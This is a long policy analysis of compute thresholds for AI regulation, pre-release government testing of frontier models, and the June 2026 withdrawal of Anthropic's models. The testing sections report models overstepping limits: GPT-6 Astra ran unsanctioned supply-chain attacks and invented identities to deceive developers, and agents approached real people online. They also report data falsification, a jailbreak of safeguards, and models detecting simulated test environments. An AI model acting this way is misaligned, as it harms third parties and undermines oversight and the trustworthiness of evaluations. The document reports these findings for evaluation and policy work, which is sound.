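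Suppose a student model with 70 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A private teacher model with a trillion active parameters generated two trillion of those tokens, which took another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the student's total is 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, even if the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Suppose instead that the teacher generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best fifth. The student trains on as much text as before, but generating the tokens now takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings the total to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the threshold.

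Counting rejected samples makes sense, because the developer needed all of them to find the good ones. The exemption for teacher models is harder to defend on the Commission's own principle, because a good teacher contributes to what the student can do. But if every student inherited its teacher's compute, a small, harmless model for summarizing emails could count as one of the largest in the world. Synthetic data that anyone can access is also exempt, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could reduce its compute total by publishing its synthetic data before training on it, though its competitors could then use the data too.

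These exemptions matter more than they would have a few years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models (which score another model's answers during training) and training in reasoning. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train models in reasoning, but not the compute used to train reward models or the teacher models used in distillation.

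The Commission's 30% tolerance matters for any model near the 10²⁵ threshold. Birch could report 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the correct figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵. The Forum's 5% is not directly comparable because it limits only the error from deliberate shortcuts, such as ignoring minor parts of the model. The Commission has good reason to allow a wide margin, since developers must make their estimates before the main training run begins. Once a developer can tell that a model will pass 10²⁵, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep monitoring the total for as long as it keeps developing the model.

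### Modifying someone else's model

The EU places its duties on a model's "provider", but most companies that adapt a model didn't train the original. It would be excessive to treat a hospital as the provider of a frontier model because it had fine-tuned one on its medical notes. The European Commission therefore regards a company that modifies another's model as the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. As a guide, it treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

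If the original model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the limit is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the hospital fine-tunes all 400 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, it uses 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the limit. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit. When one does and the original was a model with systemic risk, the company that made the modification also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

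The EU's guide sets a relative limit because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead used a fixed figure, treating a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to the EU's limit of one third for an original model trained with 10²⁶ operations. But for an original trained with 10²⁷, the EU's guide would allow more than ten times as much compute for modification as SB 1047 before the duties moved to another company.

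Original developers often keep their training compute secret. If a company modifying a model can neither find out nor estimate the original's compute, the Commission has it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the example model would therefore become a provider, with the legal duties that involves, only if it couldn't determine or estimate the original's compute.

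A more serious weakness is that a dangerous change may take very little compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. Someone could do this to an open-weight model with far less than a third of its original training compute. The Commission justifies the one-third figure partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is difficult once it has published the weights.

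### Compute spent when the model is used

None of these rules counts the computation used to run a finished model for its users, which can be large if the model reasons at length, as o1 does. The example model takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token, so a 500-token reply takes 4 × 10¹⁴. If a customer has it try a problem 100 times, reasoning for 50,000 tokens each time, and picks the best answer, the task takes 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, ten thousand times as many, but the training count stays the same.

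Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, but the second model would be well below every threshold now in force. Software that gives a model tools and a lasting memory can add further abilities without any training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute can cover reasoning models unless lawyers interpret it quite broadly. The Commission's later guidelines partly resolve this by counting the compute used to train a model to reason, but they don't count the compute it uses to reason for customers.

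Counting that compute toward the threshold would be difficult. Before release, a developer can't know how long its customers will let the model work. The total across all users can be far greater than the training compute, but it mostly reflects how popular the model is. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests also raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not. It is more practical to test the model with a large compute budget, so that the test shows what a determined user could get out of the model. This helps only with models that somebody decides to test, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends keeping training compute as the first filter for that decision.

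### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Even with a perfect count of training compute, regulators would still have to decide where to set the threshold. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* reports that in 2020 only two models had taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and that developers released over 40 such models in 2023 alone. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest training run today would be around a hundredth of the largest run in three years.

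The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has already become cheap to cross. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that much compute costs about $14 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. If a million of them could all work on one training run at that utilization, they would pass the threshold in about seven hours.

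Training methods are also improving. Research cited in the same law journal article suggests that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that continues, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today with about 6 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the EU threshold. That threshold would then miss a model as capable as those American laws now cover, while applying to dozens of others far from the frontier.

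The two trends justify opposite changes to the threshold. If a legislature wants officials to concentrate on the most advanced models, it should raise the threshold as training runs grow. If it is worried about a particular ability, such as helping a beginner make a weapon, it should lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to produce. The AI Act mostly has the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says it does not have a fixed level of capability in mind. There is less reason to raise the threshold in a law aimed at catastrophic harm, because training a bigger model does not make existing models safer.

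### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that may have exceeded it but probably did not. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred some figures from test scores. For models whose compute it knew, this method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

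*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a GovAI forecast, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, with more models added each year than the year before. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its central projection for the start of 2030 is over 200. Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats later versions built on the same training run as one, so a regulator that counted every version separately would have more models to oversee.

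These forecasts probably overstate how fast supervisory work will grow. About a dozen developers made the 33 models on the mid-2025 list, and a supervisor who already knows a company can deal with its fourth model faster than its first. New developers would be the larger burden, because each needs its own meetings, documents and legal advice. Their models may be several years behind the frontier by the time they pass 10²⁵.

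### Three ways to revise it

In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also add other indicators, such as test results. This is quicker than amending the AI Act, but the Commission still has to decide to act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. Delay causes problems,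 but frequent changes would too, because developers plan training runs well ahead and want to know which rules will apply when a run finishes.

California has given its officials less power. The Department of Technology's annual recommendations, the first of which is due by January 1, 2027, have no effect unless the legislature passes a new law. Elected legislators therefore still decide who has to comply, and developers get plenty of warning, but a recommendation can go unused for years while the technology changes. If California did act promptly, developers could lose the uniformity they have now, because New York and Illinois would have to amend their own laws to match. The federal FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them. That would address the growing number of models above the thresholds, but not models that reach the same capabilities with less compute.

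A third possibility is a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which an agency could plan its staffing around. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. The 400-billion-parameter model would be below it after pre-training and above it after reinforcement learning.

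But if a competitor then trained a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶ and the same model would no longer be covered, though it would be no less dangerous. A statute could prevent this by keeping a model covered once it had qualified. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a developer can't apply the rule without knowing the compute of the largest run, which may belong to a rival that hasn't disclosed it. An official with access to confidential figures could publish a new threshold once a year, so that developers knew it before they started training. Even then, this kind of threshold would rise as the leading companies used more compute, and a small developer like Birch would fall further below it every year.

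## Engaging with a developer before release

A threshold determines which developers officials should watch, but officials still have to decide what to do when one of them is about to release a model. Advance engagement is contact between a developer and a government before release. Typically the developer gives notice, the two sides agree on terms, officials test the model and report what they found, and the developer fixes what it can. The developer may then release the model in stages, and officials may test it again once people are using it.

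Two public bodies evaluate models before release by agreement with developers. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. UK AISI does similar work. Its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, show what such testing can find.

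### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 told several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

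The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within its terms. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

Section 3 expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but that limits only what officials can do under this section. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a separate power, export controls, against two Anthropic models.

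It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because a published test would show foreign governments which attack methods the United States worries about and would let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. However, the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. The firm also expects some foreign developers to hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

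A capability benchmark could cover Birch, the imaginary small laboratory whose model is excellent at finding software flaws but falls below every compute threshold now in force. But Birch would have to volunteer without knowing the NSA's threshold. A cyber benchmark would also fail to identify a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The agencies finished the framework for implementing section 3 at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others on August 4, but CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security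 risks but does not clearly define either. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in each review.

The framework excludes open-weight models, so researchers and small companies that publish their weights don't face a month's delay. But the case for testing before release is strongest for these models, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed the order's voluntary and phased approach (TechTarget, *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller laboratories also disliked the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). According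 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more basic weakness is that a major developer can decline to take part.

So far OpenAI has not declined. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra before release, said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it," and called the review productive. His remarks are mildly encouraging about cooperation, but outsiders can't learn from them what officials tested or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

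### First notice

Officials need advance notice of a model to prepare for its release. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose Alder, the imaginary large laboratory, settles in January on a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and plans to release the model in September. It would have to notify the Commission by mid-February at the latest. Under the American order, Alder could wait until August to give notice, or give none.

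The European notice gives officials a compute figure before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, and it does not by itself give them anything to test. The American process starts later, from the model's capabilities, so officials learn more from the first contact but have less time to act on it.

A sensible arrangement would use both kinds of notice. A short message before training would let an agency reserve staff and computing capacity, and a second message, sent once the developer had early test results, would show which specialists to bring in. Developers may worry that early notice will reveal their plans to competitors if it leaks, which is a reason to keep the first message brief. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies also want to know, while a model is still in development, whether it is likely to fall under the framework.

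### Agreeing on terms

Before handing over an unreleased model, a developer will want to know who can use it, where it will run and what its users may say about it. The executive order mentions protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders misusing their access, but leaves the details to negotiation. Under the August framework, according to Axios, officials would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them during the review, and log who used them.

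These precautions protect more than the developer's commercial secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government holding sensitive details of many companies' models becomes an attractive target for thieves. Officials can reduce that risk by using the model through an interface while it stays on the developer's servers. But the developer could then see their questions, which would be a problem if those were classified. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments.

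A developer and an agency can negotiate terms for each model or sign a standing agreement. If they negotiate for ten days after a 30-day window opens, they lose a third of the window. CAISI avoids this delay with standing agreements, which it says are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances.

The terms should also settle who can publish the findings. Developers may be more open with officials who promise confidentiality, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But if nobody publishes anything, the public cannot tell whether the review was thorough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The agency and the developer could agree beforehand that the agency will publish a summary, and that the developer may remove dangerous details or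 trade secrets but not change the conclusions. Agreeing on this after testing is harder, because the developer then knows whether the findings are embarrassing.

### Access to the model

Officials can ask for an early copy of the model or one that is nearly finished. People familiar with the August discussions told Axios that the government encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model produces results that apply to the product customers will use, and officials do not use limited time on a version the developer is about to change. However, the developer has less time to fix serious problems, and its own staff may have been using the model for weeks.

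Suppose Alder gives officials access on October 1 and plans to release the model to trusted partners on October 31. If the officials need 18 days to set up, run their tests and write up the results, Alder has 12 days left to make changes and have them checked. If access begins on October 20, they finish on November 7, a week after the partners get the model. The officials could instead run a quick set of tests on an early copy and repeat the important ones on the final version. This takes more work, but it gives Alder time to retrain the model if the early results are bad.

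When two governments want to test a model, they also have to decide who goes first. In September 2026, the US government asked that its agencies test new models before UK AISI. American officials might reasonably want to be the first to know about a dangerous capability in an American company's model, and to limit access to it until they understand it. But if they used all 30 days and UK AISI then needed 18, either the release would be delayed by 18 days or the British findings would come too late to affect it. Testing at the same time would avoid the delay and give the developer two independent sets of results.

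The wording of the executive order could make this worse. The US government would get access before trusted partners, and Axios reports that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. If UK AISI counted as one, it would have to wait until the American review was over.

Testers also need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. CAISI says developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions shows what the model could do if a user got past the safeguards or a thief stole the weights, while testing with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get out of it. A model that explains how to attack a power station only when its safeguards are off needs a different fix from one that does so in the public app, and an agency that tests only one configuration cannot tell the two cases apart.

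It also helps to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Apollo Research, a private organization that tests models for deception, had this access to Astra for two days but had not had it for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For some of its comparisons, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it therefore had to go back to an older model, GPT-5.5. (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.)

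### Running the tests

UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack outsiders when told only to solve a cybersecurity exercise, because AI agents from several developers had recently done so during tests. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other AI models simulated the computers and people Astra dealt with, so nothing it did could reach the real internet. The testers turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the programs that normally detect and block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

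Astra carried out a range of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. It invented identities to deceive software developers and won their trust with useful contributions before offering malicious code. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which UK AISI tested less.

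The instructions made a large difference. In one comparison in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only two of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Explicit instructions are therefore an easy precaution for anyone who uses the model for security work, but they do not solve the problem. In the runs UK AISI examined for this behaviour, Astra regularly considered what the exercise allowed and still often went beyond it. It often tried to ask permission, but sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated replies.

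These results are hard to interpret because Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think nothing was real, the tests are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real company. UK AISI was running further experiments on this when OpenAI released the model. UK AISI also noted that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so there is little reassurance in a model attacking only when it believes nothing is real.

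A more realistic test can itself be dangerous. The software developer Simon Willison quotes UK AISI's technical paper on an incident between July 25 and 28, 2026. Agents with internet access took unsanctioned action online in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two exercises. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and approached the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no real harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents targeted real people and organizations in ten runs, and that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both in configurations customers cannot buy. On October 1, UK AISI published an update on how it had made its testing more secure and what it still had to do.

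Testers also need enough runs to catch rare behavior. Apollo tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research task, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). At that rate, a tester with time for only 100 runs would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data (0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84). GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to reveal the problem. Rare failures still matter because customers may run a popular model millions of times a day.

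### Findings and fixes

A finding is most useful if the developer can reproduce it. OpenAI asked the four private companies that tried to get around Astra's safeguards for complete records of their attacks, so that its engineers could repeat and block them. OpenAI also let the companies see which part of the safeguards had stopped each attempt. The companies found no attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with attack software, and OpenAI added protections against them.

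Classified findings are harder for developers to use. The executive order says the government should share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". An engineer who hears only that the model crossed a secret threshold can't tell what to change, so at least some of the developer's staff need security clearances or an unclassified version of the results.

The quickest fix is usually a filter around the model. It can be ready in days, but it protects people only where the developer runs the model. Training the model to behave differently changes the model itself, but it takes longer and can affect other behavior, so officials may have to repeat tests. Stricter safeguards also hinder legitimate users. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but answered 95.3%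 of harmless requests, down from 99%.

The effect of government testing on Astra is hard to determine. OpenAI published UK AISI's main findings on the day of release. It also introduced a monitor that can pause or end a conversation if it detects signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions. The monitor addresses the kind of behavior UK AISI found, but OpenAI says it developed the monitor from its experience of using Astra internally, so UK AISI's testing may not have led to it.

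In the clearest example of a test stopping a release, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. According to Eastern Eye, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting accurately on its work. UK AISI had found that GPT-6 Astra similarly failed to stay within bounds. OpenAI's results make UK AISI's finding more credible, but they do not show that the finding caused the cancellation.

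### Staged release

If a model is good at finding software flaws, it makes sense to give it to defenders first, so that a bank or a hospital network can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool. But this makes everyone else wait, including smaller security companies whose competitors may already have the model.

A developer can also release the model to everyone but reserve its riskiest abilities for vetted users. OpenAI did this with Astra through a program called Daybreak, which it is opening in phases. When asked for working code to prove that a flaw was exploitable, the standard version completed 2.4% of the tasks and the version for approved defenders completed 92%. The approved version was still heavily restricted, and fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced and arbitrary cyber tasks. This approach lets the public use the model without waiting,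 but it depends on the developer's ability to check who its users are.

The hardest question is who should choose the first users. Officials may know which power companies are most exposed, and the developer knows which customers can use the model well, so the order's plan for them to choose together is reasonable. But a government could use this power to reward its friends. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that it could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Ropes & Gray raises the concern that companies with early access will gain an advantage over their competitors.

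When OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June, Altman told staff that officials would be approving access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). He supported extensive safety testing but publicly objected to the government "picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. It would be safer to publish the criteria for early access, set a date on which the restriction ends unless officials give a reason to extend it, and let companies that are refused access ask for a review.

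### After release

Testing should continue after release, because millions of users will try things that a few dozen testers did not. Developers also keep changing their products. Within four weeks of releasing Astra, OpenAI had added an always-on agent built on it, released two smaller models in the same family and revised some of its test results. CAISI's agreements provide for assessment after release, so it does not have to negotiate access again each time.

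The two sides still have to decide which changes call for new tests. They could retest when the developer gives the model new tools, lets it work longer without supervision, or weakens a safeguard the original findings relied on. This would be more practical than repeating every test after each update, which would exhaust the testers, or waiting for the next major version, which could miss an important change in between. Cosmetic changes, such as a new color scheme in the app, would not need new tests.

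### How engagement goes wrong

Testers can do little except suggest another filter if they receive the model after the developer has promised customers a launch date, or deliver their findings after the first customers have it. The publication date of their report is a poor guide to whether they had access early enough. UK AISI published its own account of Astra 25 days after the release, but the tests took place beforehand and OpenAI had the results in time to publish them at launch. Outsiders need to know when access began, which a developer could disclose without revealing anything sensitive.

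One sign that testers had too little time is that they decline to draw conclusions. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and the model often said it was being evaluated. For both reasons, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Anyone who cited those rates as proof of safety would be misusing them. Other signs are a small number of test runs, or a report that leaves out dangers the agency had planned to examine. An agency short of specialists will run into these problems even with a full 30 days.

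Findings that lead to no change are harder to spot. A release that goes ahead on schedule is weak evidence that the developer ignored a finding, since many tests find no serious problem and some problems are easy to fix. A serious finding that the developer does not answer is stronger evidence, especially if the same failure appears in its next model. UK AISI's figures for unsanctioned attacks rise over three successive OpenAI models, but they do not show that OpenAI had earlier warnings and ignored them. To establish that, the agency would need to record when it reported each problem, what the developer changed or why it changed nothing, and how the model did when the agency repeated the test.

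## The withdrawn and delayed models of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. Officials had seen all of these models before release. But Executive Order 14409 was only days old and the agencies had not yet written its framework, so officials and developers worked out what to do through phone calls, meetings and private letters.

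### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations that would use it to find and fix software flaws.

Trust was already low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organizations to use an earlier version of Mythos and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

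Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that on June 12 senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

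At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Americans were still allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone that evening.

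On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use it. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an extra classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, but that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Within days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, users were complaining that the model refused basic biology questions too.

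### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials feared that attackers could now use the hacking capabilities Anthropic had tried to restrict. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber capabilities. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

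Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call.

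In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and that none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic told Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) that it had explicit government approval to deploy Fable 5.

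Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. Amazon's report included one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic later got the same result from all eight other models it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If a criminal could get the same help elsewhere, the jailbreak added little danger. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

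But Anthropic was defending a product, and officials may have had evidence they didn't publish. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The reporters could not learn what the suspicion was based on. If the suspicion was correct, officials had a much better reason to hurry than the one Anthropic was responding to.

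CAISI's role is puzzling. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, and that such assessments were CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic is describing CAISI's view fairly, the department still has to explain why it acted against a model whose safeguards its own experts rated so highly.

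### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos, a source told Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. On June 26, OpenAI opened it to about 20 customers. The company proposed the customers and the government responded, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

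Altman objected to officials picking his customers. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems, and should not become the default. The company had agreed to the process because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). But a week earlier, Lutnick had written that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports.

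| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Ordered the company to obtain licenses under export control law | Asked the company to limit its release |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
| First permitted users | From June 26, listed organizations, for Mythos 5 only | About 20 customers, with government feedback on the names |
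| Wait for public access | 19 days, for Fable 5 | 13 days |

The order did more damage because people had already built Fable 5 into their work. It was also poorly matched to the danger, since Lutnick's letter did not stop American criminals from using the model but did bar Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have helped fix it.

Still, people can challenge a legal order in court. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code or underlying technology, was not an export. In its letter to Anthropic, the department took the opposite view. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. A security company that wanted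 GPT-5.6 but was not among the first 20 customers had no comparable order to challenge.

OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the company had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. But by late June it knew what the government could do to a company that resisted. In July, Kessler told the House committee that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" for developers that did not follow the executive order, which makes the order's voluntary process look much less voluntary.

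The two cases differed in too many ways to show that informal requests work better than legal orders. OpenAI had not yet released its model, and nobody had publicly reported a comparable jailbreak of it. Anthropic was also in a separate fight with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute had influenced the export controls, but outsiders cannot check his claim. The 13 days are also hard to attribute to the government, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing by people before a full launch.

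### What a settled procedure would have changed

Nobody had published a standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to be withdrawn. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to honor the executive order, though the order had no framework yet. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no current model could meet that demand. If every model fails a test, officials can choose which company to punish.

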